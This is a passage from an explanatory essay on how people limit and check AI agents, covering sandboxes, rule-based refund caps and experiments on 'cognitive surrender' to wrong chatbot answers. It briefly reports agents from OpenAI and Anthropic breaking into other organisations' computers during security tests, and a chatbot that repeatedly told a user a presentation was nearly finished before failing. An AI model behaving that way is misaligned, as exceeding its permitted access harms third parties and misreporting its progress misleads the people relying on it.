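A firm can limit the damage each error does instead of catching more errors. An agent that works in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, can delete only what is in there. This lowers *L*, and with it the need to check. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but a lot of work to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new thing the agent may do. The alternative is to switch off all permission requests without a sandbox, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

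Other firms use ordinary software to limit what the model can do. In a shop, for example, an AI model could read a complaint and work out that the customer wants a refund. A fixed rule would then allow the refund only if the purchase was less than 30 days old and cost under £50. However badly the model misread the message, it couldn't give away more than £50. The shop can test the rule like any other program, and it needs to check only enough of the model's readings to keep the total lost to mistaken refunds small.

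In late 2025, Salesforce, which sells software for sales and customer service, began promoting a way to combine fixed rules with a language model in its agents. Salesforce makes money from both, so this promotion is weak evidence that the combination works better. But it suggests that the company expected its customers to want some steps to run the same way every time.

Limits on AI agents work only if the agents stay within them. METR (August 2026) and Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. The data from Claude Code and from the company that He and colleagues studied were collected before these reports came out, so they can't show whether people delegated less afterwards.

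### People also accept wrong answers

People often rely too much on AI, though their reluctance to use it gets much of the attention. In one 2025 experiment, explanations led people to rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people adopt an AI's wrong answers when they are free to ignore them.

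The researchers used seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people answered on their own and 238 could consult a chatbot if they wished. The participants didn't know that the researchers had set up the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

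People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time, compared with 92.7% when it was right. Their accuracy depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right. These figures cover all the questions, whether or not people consulted it:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
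| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with a chatbot were also more confident than people without one (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

The figure of 79.8% overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway. People without a chatbot got only about 46% of these questions right. If those who consulted it would otherwise have done about as well, its wrong answers reduced their score from about 46% to 20% at most, because they followed it on the rest. That is still a large drop for questions that most adults could check with a pencil.

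Still, it may not have been foolish to follow the chatbot. Ordinary chatbots aren't designed to get half of such questions wrong, and participants had no reason to expect that this one was. In the first experiment, they also gained little by being right. With a low *p* and an *L* close to zero, checking would not have been worth the effort under the checking rule.

In the third experiment, the researchers paid half of the 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this group rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, so they still followed most of it. The increase fits the rule, since the money increased *L* and the feedback showed that *p* was high. The experiment can't separate the two effects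 because the same people got both.

In the second experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice about equally often with a 30-second limit (72.3%) and without one (74.6%). The limit did make the questions harder, reducing people's accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who had no limit apparently didn't use much of their extra time to check the chatbot's advice.

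In the first experiment, people who said they trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but the choice of model matters little because the researchers decided when it would be wrong. A bigger limitation is that the questions were puzzles designed to mislead. An accountant looking at familiar figures may well notice more errors.

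### Unchecked use doesn't prove trust

People may use AI's work without checking it even if they don't trust it. A reviewer who approves a change without reading it may suspect it has mistakes but have thirty more to review that morning. An employee may use a model because her manager requires it. Others know that someone else will test the result, or don't mind if it is wrong.

For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One of them, a business owner they call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much in other parts of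 her life.

A medical student in the same study had asked an AI for investment advice and received an invented figure. He laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." He was a frequent user, so his distrust would have shown up in an opinion poll but not in a usage log.

Beacock and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, conclude that trust alone can't explain how people use chatbots over time. They recruited people who used chatbots every day, so anyone who had stopped after a bad mistake wasn't in the study. The study therefore shows that some people keep using chatbots after serious errors, but not how many.

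Using AI without checking its work isn't proof of good judgement, even when nothing seems to go wrong. Someone who never checks can't estimate *p*, and can easily assume there were no errors because they didn't see any. Panko's students were in this position, and they were far too confident in their spreadsheets. A manager who checks ten payslips a month may say that she trusts the model less than a colleague who checks none does, but if an update breaks it, she will probably find out before her staff do.
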